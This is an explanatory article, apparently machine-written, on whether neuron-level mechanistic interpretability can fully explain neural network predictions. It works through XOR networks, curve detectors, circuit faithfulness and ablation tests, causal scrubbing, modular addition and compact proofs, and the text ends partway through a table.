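# Can Neuron-Level Mechanistic Interpretability Fully Explain a Neural Network's Predictions?

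## What is a neuron-level explanation of a network's prediction?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by working out what its internal parts compute. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, using example data, so nobody writes the rules the finished network follows. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. They cite Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, state a stronger aim, which is to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode.

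A neuron-level explanation accounts for a network's prediction in terms of its neurons, the network's smallest computing units. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes work of this kind from 2015 and 2016, before the practice had its name. Researchers inspected language-processing networks by hand and came across single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

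### From input to output

A network takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. In a simple network, each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The final layer gives each possible output a score called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. One run from input to logits is called a forward pass. The weights stay fixed between forward passes, while the activations change with the input.

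Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network computes exclusive-or, which equals 1 when the two inputs differ and 0 when they match. *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks* (Ma, 2025), a recap of a textbook chapter, explains why this function needs hidden neurons. If the four possible inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should yield 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. Algebra also shows this, because for any weighted sum plus a constant, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0), but exclusive-or requires the first total to be 0 and the second to be 2.

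| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With both inputs off, the sums inside the two neurons are 0 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is 0. With only one input on, the sums are 1 and 0, so only the first neuron is active and the output is 1. With both on, the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

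The first neuron counts how many inputs are on, and the second is active only when both are on. The output is the first neuron's count, minus two when the second neuron is active. The network outputs 0 for (1,1) because the first neuron contributes two and the second cancels it.

The account also lets us predict what altered networks will do. Changing the −2 to −1 makes the output for (1,1) equal 1, so the network computes ordinary "or". Holding h2 at zero, which researchers call ablation, leaves only the count as the output. The account also shows where the label "exclusive-or" stops being accurate. The output depends only on the sum of the inputs, rising from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1 and falling after that, so inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 produce an output of 1 although they do not differ.

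### Features, circuits and curve detectors

A person chose the weights of that network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that trained networks can be read in the same way. They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, and made three claims that they called speculative.

Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the basic units of these networks and that researchers can study them rigorously. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether in one neuron or in a combination of them. The second is that researchers can also study circuits rigorously. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. On this view, once researchers know the features at both ends of a connection, the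 weight between them becomes meaningful, and they can read an algorithm off the weights. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

Their best-studied example is a family of ten neurons, called curve detectors, in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds most strongly to a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation, and together they cover roughly the full circle of orientations. The network developed these detectors even though it was trained only to classify images correctly.

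Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. When a computer adjusts an image to make one of them as active as possible, a curve appears. The photographs that activate it most contain curves at the expected angle, and artificial drawings of curves also activate it. If the image rotates, one detector stops responding as the detector for the next angle starts. The other three arguments are about connections between neurons. The incoming weights implement a plausible method for finding curves, later neurons use the detectors to recognise circles and spirals, and a person who understands the method can write working weights from scratch.

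*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examined one of the ten more closely. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, according to whether they contained a suitable curve. Nearly all the images with strong activations did. But the neuron is active in about 11% of cases, usually only slightly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in most of those images. Weighted by the size of the activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and did find faint curves in many of the pictures Cammarata had marked as having none. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves at this angle" is therefore a good description of the neuron's function but only a rough guide to its activation.

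The connection from an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position in a small patch of the image. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of the curve. At each point along the curve, an early detector that matches the local direction raises the later neuron's activation, and one facing the opposite way lowers it. Olah and colleagues also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

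Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) give the strongest evidence that they had the main idea right in *Curve Circuits*, where they built an artificial version of the circuit by hand and compared it with the original on drawn curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons behaved approximately like the natural ones. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter, reports that one author set the weights without looking at the original network, and that the circuit takes around 50,000 parameters. The design can still be described in a few lines. Simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, which combine into full curves, and at every stage the positive weights run along the tangent of the shape being built. The description is short because the neurons are rotated copies of one another, so understanding one is enough to understand the rest.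 By Shah's figure, this cuts the work about fiftyfold. Unlike the original, the artificial circuit was not robust to colour and texture.

Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, all image classifiers with designs related to InceptionV1's. A vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, later provided a better test. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a circuit in it that builds lines out of colour contrasts and curves out of lines, much as InceptionV1 does. This is only one low-level visual feature, so it is little evidence about whether networks also share more abstract features.

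Later work on the same ten neurons has raised doubt about whether the neuron is the right unit. At some angles, none of the ten responds well. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched the layer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Gorton found further curve detectors spread across combinations of neurons, including some neurons that had previously looked uninterpretable. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the original neurons and Gorton's additions as fragments of a single continuous representation of orientation.

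Other neurons in InceptionV1 can't be given a single description. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found nothing the three have in common. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs are called polysemantic. They make circuits hard to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. The usual explanation for them is superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron devoted to cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

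### Neurons in a language model

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, and their neurons sit in a more elaborate structure. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the beginning of the residual stream: the running sum of vectors at each token position, which every attention head and MLP layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as the starting vector plus everything that the components have added since:

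h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the key at each position it can attend to, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it adds to the current position's residual stream. An MLP layer processes each position separately through a set of hidden units, and "neuron" in a language model means one of these units. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to produce a logit for every token that could come next.

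In Barez and colleagues' textbook version of the transformer, the neurons use ReLU. Many current models, including Llama and OLMo, use gated neurons instead. A gated neuron has three weight vectors, often called gate, up and down, and its activation is

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

Here x is the residual stream at one position after rescaling, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A large positive dot product means that the stream points strongly in the direction of that weight vector. The neuron first computes gate · x and applies SiLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). This function is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, and it dips to about −0.28 in between. The neuron then multiplies the result by up · x to get its activation. It multiplies its down vector, which is the same for every input,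 by this activation and adds the product to the residual stream.

Suppose gate · x is 2 and up · x is −3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts 5.3 times its down vector from the stream. If gate · x were −6 instead, the activation would be about 0.04, and the neuron would have almost no effect. A gated neuron can therefore add or subtract multiples of its down vector, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add multiples of its output vector or leave the stream unchanged.

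Part of a neuron's role is visible in its weights alone. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the directions neurons read with the directions they write in 12 language models. Neurons in the early-to-middle layers tended to strengthen directions already present in the residual stream, while those in later layers tended more towards weakening them.

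Inferring a neuron's behavior from its weights can be misleading, though. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose down vector points towards the word "again", while its gate and up vectors both point away from it. Because the gate and up vectors are so similar, one would expect gate · x and up · x to have the same sign, which makes the activation positive. But in 67.7% of activations over about 20 million tokens of text, the gate value was positive and the up value was negative, so the neuron suppressed "again", typically where the next word was an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In about 17% of cases, both values were negative, so their product was positive and the neuron promoted "again". The strongest of these cases were in places where "again" made sense, such as just after the word "once". Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious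 pattern in the other two sign combinations.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a neuron directly changes a token's logit by its activation times the dot product of its down vector with that token's unembedding vector, ignoring a final rescaling. The neuron may also have indirect effects, since later attention heads and neurons take the altered stream as input. A neuron-level explanation of one prediction would identify the neurons with large direct or indirect effects, describe what each responds to, and trace the connections from the input text to the highest logit.

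### What an explanation adds to the weights

An explanation of a network's predictions has to be shorter than the weights and in terms that a person can follow. A way of deriving the outputs is not enough, because the weights already provide one. Anyone who has them can run a forward pass and obtain the logits with no theory of what any neuron means, and still not understand why the network made that prediction.

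A neuron-level explanation should also apply to inputs that nobody has tried. Running the network gives results for new inputs too, but only one at a time. The account of the exclusive-or network covers every pair of numbers at once, including fractions, while the table of results covers only four pairs. This coverage matters far more for a language model, because nobody can run it on every possible text.

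These demands conflict. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can correctly establish that an MLP layer retrieves facts about Paris and still miss other ways the model reaches the same answer. Checking for such gaps requires separate tests. The account of the curve detectors is short and clear partly because it omits the handling of colour and texture, as well as the small weights that nobody understood. Filling in each omission makes the account more accurate but also longer, and a version with no omissions could be as long as the list of weights.

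## When would such an explanation be complete, and how is that tested?

Whether an explanation leaves anything out depends on what it is supposed to cover. To "fully explain" a network's predictions could mean any of four things:

- explaining one prediction, such as why a model continued a particular sentence with "Mary"
- explaining one behaviour on a set of prompts, such as how the model picks the right name in all sentences of that type
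- explaining everything the network does on data like its training data
- explaining its output on every possible input

The explanation of the exclusive-or network meets the last of these standards because it is exact for any pair of numbers. Showing the same for a language model would require a mathematical proof, since no amount of testing would be enough. Most of the tests below concern one behaviour on a set of prompts.

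The circuit that researchers find depends heavily on the prompts they choose. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They presented the task in several sentence templates and looked for the circuit behind each answer. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. An explanation of agreement in one template may therefore fail in another. Since a task can be phrased in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers them all.

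### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that researchers have tested more often than any other. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

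To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside it and checked how strongly the model still preferred "Mary" to "John". They measured this by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model over 100,000 sentences.

A raw logit difference is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, whose circuits consist of neurons, use two normalised scores:

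faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(circuit removed) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the average logit difference over the prompts, and "nothing" means that every component is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 for the full model and 0.2 with everything ablated. It is 2.7 when only the circuit is kept and 0.6 when only the circuit is removed. Faithfulness is (2.7 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2), or 0.89, and completeness is (0.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2), or 0.14. The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour, but something outside it can also produce a little of it.

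Both scores are needed because networks contain redundant components. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, a circuit with just one of them has a perfect faithfulness score of 1. But removing that circuit changes nothing, so its completeness score is also 1, the worst result. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found redundant "backup" heads that normally do not copy the name to the output, but do so when the usual heads are ablated. Such heads make completeness difficult to test, because the ablation itself activates a different mechanism. The researchers' circuit included the backup heads but still failed their most challenging tests.

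The entire network, treated as a circuit, always scores perfectly on both formulas. Researchers therefore add a third criterion, minimality, which requires that a circuit contain no components irrelevant to the task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned criteria like these into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. The study also found that removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

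The name circuit also has a gap that these scores do not measure. Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLP layers when testing it, so every neuron in GPT-2 small was still running. When they did ablate every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. Their account explains how attention heads move names, but not what the neurons contribute.

### What replaces an ablated component

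Removing a component from a forward pass means replacing its output with another value, because later components take that output as input. The simplest substitute is zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another input drawn at random.

The exclusive-or network shows how much this choice can matter. Its second hidden neuron, h2, is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so its mean over the four possible inputs is 0.25. The table gives the network's average squared error over those inputs when each method is used to replace h2's activation.

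| Ablation of h2 | Value used | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Resampling | 1 a quarter of the time, otherwise 0 | 1.5 |

The neuron and the inputs are the same in every row, yet the neuron looks twice as important under resampling as under mean ablation.

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an activation's average as a kind of constant. They used averages over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This keeps the information that a name should come next but removes which name it should be. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that averages are also unsuitable. A component may never take its average value on a real input, and holding it there removes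 variation that the rest of the network might depend on. Resampling at least uses activations that the network produces on real inputs.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices change the name circuit's score. The score was the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, which Wang and colleagues had reported as 87%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating the heads at every token position also gave lower scores than the original test, which had spared each head at the positions where the circuit uses it. Scores also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and on how many sentences were used to compute the mean.

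Researchers also choose whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them. Keeping a whole component lets it use connections outside the circuit, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that this can make a circuit look better than it is. For the name circuit, however, Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when they kept only the circuit's own connections, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed.

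A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out parts of the network that work against the right answer, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the name they attend to. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports the most extreme example here, a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%. A score that high is a failure, since the aim is to match the model.

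Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Zero ablation destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include whatever supplies it. If activations are instead replaced with averages from similar sentences, the circuit only has to choose between the names. They showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so replacing its value with one from another input (resampling) changes nothing, while zeroing it removes information the model needs. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit but tested search methods that used resampling, and they concluded that the methods fell short. When Miller and colleagues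 used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods found it perfectly.

### Averages and single prompts

Even with a fixed method, a good average can hide large errors. For example, the full model might have a logit difference of 3.0 on each of two prompts, and the fully ablated model a difference of 0. If the circuit alone gives 6.5 on one prompt and −0.5 on the other, its average is 3.0 and its faithfulness is 1. Yet the circuit explains neither prediction, because its logit difference is more than double the full model's on the first prompt and favors the wrong name on the second.

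Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gave a much higher figure than Wang and colleagues' method, which took the percentage of the averages.

Wu and colleagues argue that the most extreme scores are largely harmless, because they come from dividing by a small number. If the full model prefers one name by a logit difference of only 0.01, a circuit that gives 0.5 scores 5,000%, even though it is off by less than half a logit. Dividing by a small number can also distort an average. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured how far a circuit's faithfulness can shift when only the sample of 200 test prompts changes. The median shift was 5.6 percentage points, but one shift was about 122 points, in a case where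 the full model scored almost the same as the fully ablated one.

This defence does not cover cases in which the circuit and the model give different answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, avoided division and checked whether the circuit gave the same name as the model on each prompt. Under mean ablation, the name circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong, because the circuit usually gave the correct answer on those prompts. Under resampling, the circuit's faithfulness fell to 0.644, but the share of the model's errors it reproduced rose to 40.6%.

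GPT-2 small makes so few errors on this task, 225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts, that they hardly affect the average. But rarity can't be the whole reason for the gap. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a model from Google's Gemma family was wrong on 38% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to find circuits. One of those circuits matched 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

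Another possible reason is that models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong answers the model had given by similar margins. Some of the gaps on the science questions shrank, but every circuit they tested on the name task still did worse on errors. They then searched for missing parts and found that the name circuit lacked some that decide particular answers. Adding 63 pairs of a head and a token position raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced on fresh prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

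One remedy is to report the worst cases as well as the average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits, including the name circuit, differ most from the full model. Some of these inputs look ordinary.

### Testing what the parts compute

Faithfulness and completeness concern which components matter, so a circuit could score perfectly on both even if the description of what its parts do is wrong. Two methods test that description by swapping activations between inputs.

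Causal scrubbing makes every swap that should be harmless if the description is right. In one of Redwood Research's examples, a network receives three numbers and has internal parts A, B, C and D. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. C and the third number should play no role. The test then runs as follows, with inputs chosen here for illustration:

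1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). D should represent "true".
2. Draw a random input on which D should also represent "true", such as (8, 0, 4). On this input, A should be true and B false.
3. Draw a separate input for each part. A needs one whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and B needs one whose second number is not, such as (7, 2, 5). Any input will do for C.
4. Go one step further back. Keep the first number of A's input and the second number of B's, and take the others from random inputs.
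5. Compute D and the network's output from this patchwork. Repeat the process for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with that of the intact network.

If the hypothesis is correct, the scrubbed network should perform as well as before. A drop means that some of the discarded information mattered.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Its hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The full hypothesis recovered 72% of the network's performance, where 100% is its normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. Two less detailed versions recovered 88% and 84%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, which makes the test harder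 to pass.

The second test concerned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after A if AB appeared earlier. The usual simple account of induction in a two-layer model recovered only 35%. Redwood Research raised the figure to 86% by letting the model match three tokens at a time and information flow along more paths.

Passing the test does not guarantee that a hypothesis is right. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also miss parts of the network that suppress a useful rule of thumb, if the test includes only inputs where the rule works. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind the method, later called its measure the most reasonable one available by a wide margin. But he also thought that no one had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and the poor scores helped persuade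 the team to give up interpretability research. Another researcher replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, including one trained on modular arithmetic.

Causal abstraction tests an explanation by making swaps that should change the network's output and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is a simple algorithm that adds the first two digits and then adds the third. The next step is to pick a place in the network that might hold the intermediate sum, and the last is to test the hypothesis with a swap, called an interchange intervention.

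In the algorithm, the intermediate sum is 3 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 9 for (4, 5, 6). Replacing the 3 with the 9 while the algorithm processes (1, 2, 3) gives 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then does the same to the network, copying the activations at the chosen place from its run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3). If the network also outputs 12, that is evidence that the intermediate sum is stored there. The correct answers to the two problems are 6 and 15, so an output of 12 is hard to get by accident.

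The hypothesis holds exactly only if the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, and the place that holds the third digit passes the same test. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs, so a computer can check every pair in the stated range.

Real language tasks are much too large for this. Geiger and colleagues studied Google's language model BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. They sampled 1,000 examples that the model got right and tried all the swaps between them, testing one intermediate step of a logical algorithm at a time. They measured partial success by the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted result. For almost every step, they found a substantial group in BERT, and much smaller ones in an older type of network that performed the task poorly.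 The algorithm therefore partially explains BERT, within those groups. Because they tested each step separately, the results do not show that the whole algorithm holds at once.

Interchange intervention accuracy is a less strict measure. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an introduction to the method, describes it as a network's accuracy under such swaps, where an answer is correct if it matches the algorithm's. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score badly, which means it reaches its answers in some way other than the algorithm's. The method's main practical difficulty is that an algorithm's variables could be stored in any combination of activations, and a large network has far too many combinations to try.

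### How much of the loss is recovered?

None of these tests is suited to explaining everything a network does on its training data, because that includes countless behaviours that nobody has listed. Researchers instead use the network's loss, which for a language model measures how much probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. They replace part of the model with the explanation's version of it, such as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the residual stream, and calculate

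loss recovered = (L(ablated) − L(replaced)) / (L(ablated) − L(original))

L(ablated) is the loss with that part set to zero. If the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 12.0 with the part ablated and 2.2 with the reconstruction in its place, the loss recovered is 9.8 / 10.0, or 98%.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that figures like this are misleading. Setting the whole residual stream to zero destroys the model's performance, so the denominator is huge and almost any working substitute scores above 90%. Bushnaq proposes measuring the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the altered one. Loss falls very slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute.

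If loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, a simplified version of the curves researchers have measured, a model trained with about 15% of the original's compute would reach a loss of 2.2. A loss of 2.5 would still count as 95% recovered, but a model could reach it with about 1% of the original's compute.

Bushnaq estimated that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder at a single layer usually made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was about a tenth, for an autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. Tracing a circuit through several layers takes several autoencoders, which could degrade performance further.

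Other researchers agreed that loss recovered overstates how well autoencoders perform, but pointed out that the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find. Some would rather judge an autoencoder by how useful it is in practice. Bushnaq also noted that keeping the model's original neurons gives a perfect reconstruction, which would recover 100% of the loss on either scale without explaining anything.

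## Has any trained network been explained completely?

Some networks have so few possible inputs that they can be tested on all of them, which removes the problems with averages and samples. The best-known claim of a complete explanation concerns such a network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) report that they fully reverse engineered the algorithm a small transformer uses to add numbers modulo 113.

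### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network reads two numbers, a and b, and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to add nearly all the others correctly as well.

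The algorithm they found works on circles:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two angles into one, using the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
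3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights multiply these two values by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and add the results. By another identity, the sum is cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the waves, so the logit of c is roughly Σ cos(w(a+b−c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is 2π times k(a+b−c)/113, so k(a+b−c) has to be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, a+b−c must be a multiple of 113. Of the 113 candidates, only the correct answer satisfies this. Every wave therefore peaks only at the correct answer, and so does their sum.

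A single wave would be enough in principle, but the right answer would beat the runner-up by only 0.0015. Waves of different frequencies have different runners-up, so adding them widens the lead. A smaller clock shows the effect. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, with frequencies 1 and 2:

| Candidate c | Wave with k = 1 | Wave with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
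| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with either wave alone and by 1.60 with both. The trained network uses five waves, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no other candidate would score more than about 2.6.

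Nanda and colleagues found these waves in every part of the network. The weights that encode the input numbers have noticeable strength at only six frequencies, and the later parts use five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation across inputs. The neurons also fall into groups by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons that handle frequency 14 affect the logits only through waves of that frequency. The five waves together explain 95% of the variance in the logits.

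The ablations support the account too. When the researchers replaced the 433 neurons' activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially. The neurons' activations influence the logits mainly through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. With those ten removed, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

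The account still isn't exact. It fits 79 of the neurons less well, and 5% of the variance in the logits lies outside the five waves. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the logits cut the loss by 70%, so the leftover part makes the network slightly worse at adding than the account suggests. This matters little for understanding how the network adds, but reproducing its exact logits would require the leftover part as well.

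The account of the neurons also had a gap. The algorithm requires products of sines and cosines, but a ReLU neuron can only add up its inputs and cut off negative totals. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier work had shown what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. The paper explains this step for related networks that add by a different algorithm, in which the neurons receive waves in half the angle, w(a+b)/2, and have to produce waves in the full angle.

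Each neuron in Yip and colleagues' networks responds to a wave shifted by its own amount φ, and its output weights form a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Apart from a scaling factor, adding up the neurons' contributions therefore approximates an integral over all possible shifts:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

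Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under a curve, and the rectangles add up to the wave that the algorithm uses. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 networks and used it to calculate a limit on the layer's error without running every pair of numbers. The neuron-level explanation succeeds here even though the result appears only in the sum and no single neuron computes anything of interest.

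### Turning an explanation into a proof

You can check the modular addition network's accuracy by running it on all 12,769 input pairs, but an explanation should make some of that checking unnecessary. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to test explanations by how short a proof of a network's accuracy they allow.

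Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. These networks have one attention head and no MLP layer, so they contain no neurons. The explanation is that the head attends mostly to large numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

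Each proof combines a calculation with a general argument. The calculation uses a network's weights to produce a lower bound on its accuracy, and the argument shows that this bound is valid for any weights. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the calculation assumes the values that would reduce accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. Unlike the zero, mean and resampling ablations that researchers use to test circuits, a pessimal ablation can't make an explanation look better than it is.

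One of their proofs uses the fact that the output is built from an attention-weighted average. Suppose the input is 7, 12, 50 and 30. If the network gives 50 for every sequence that ends in 30 and contains only 50, 30 and 7, or only 50, 30 and 12, it must also give 50 for the original sequence. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and it can assume the worst order for them because position hardly affects these networks. Shorter proofs also use the finding that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. They group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the group.

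| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
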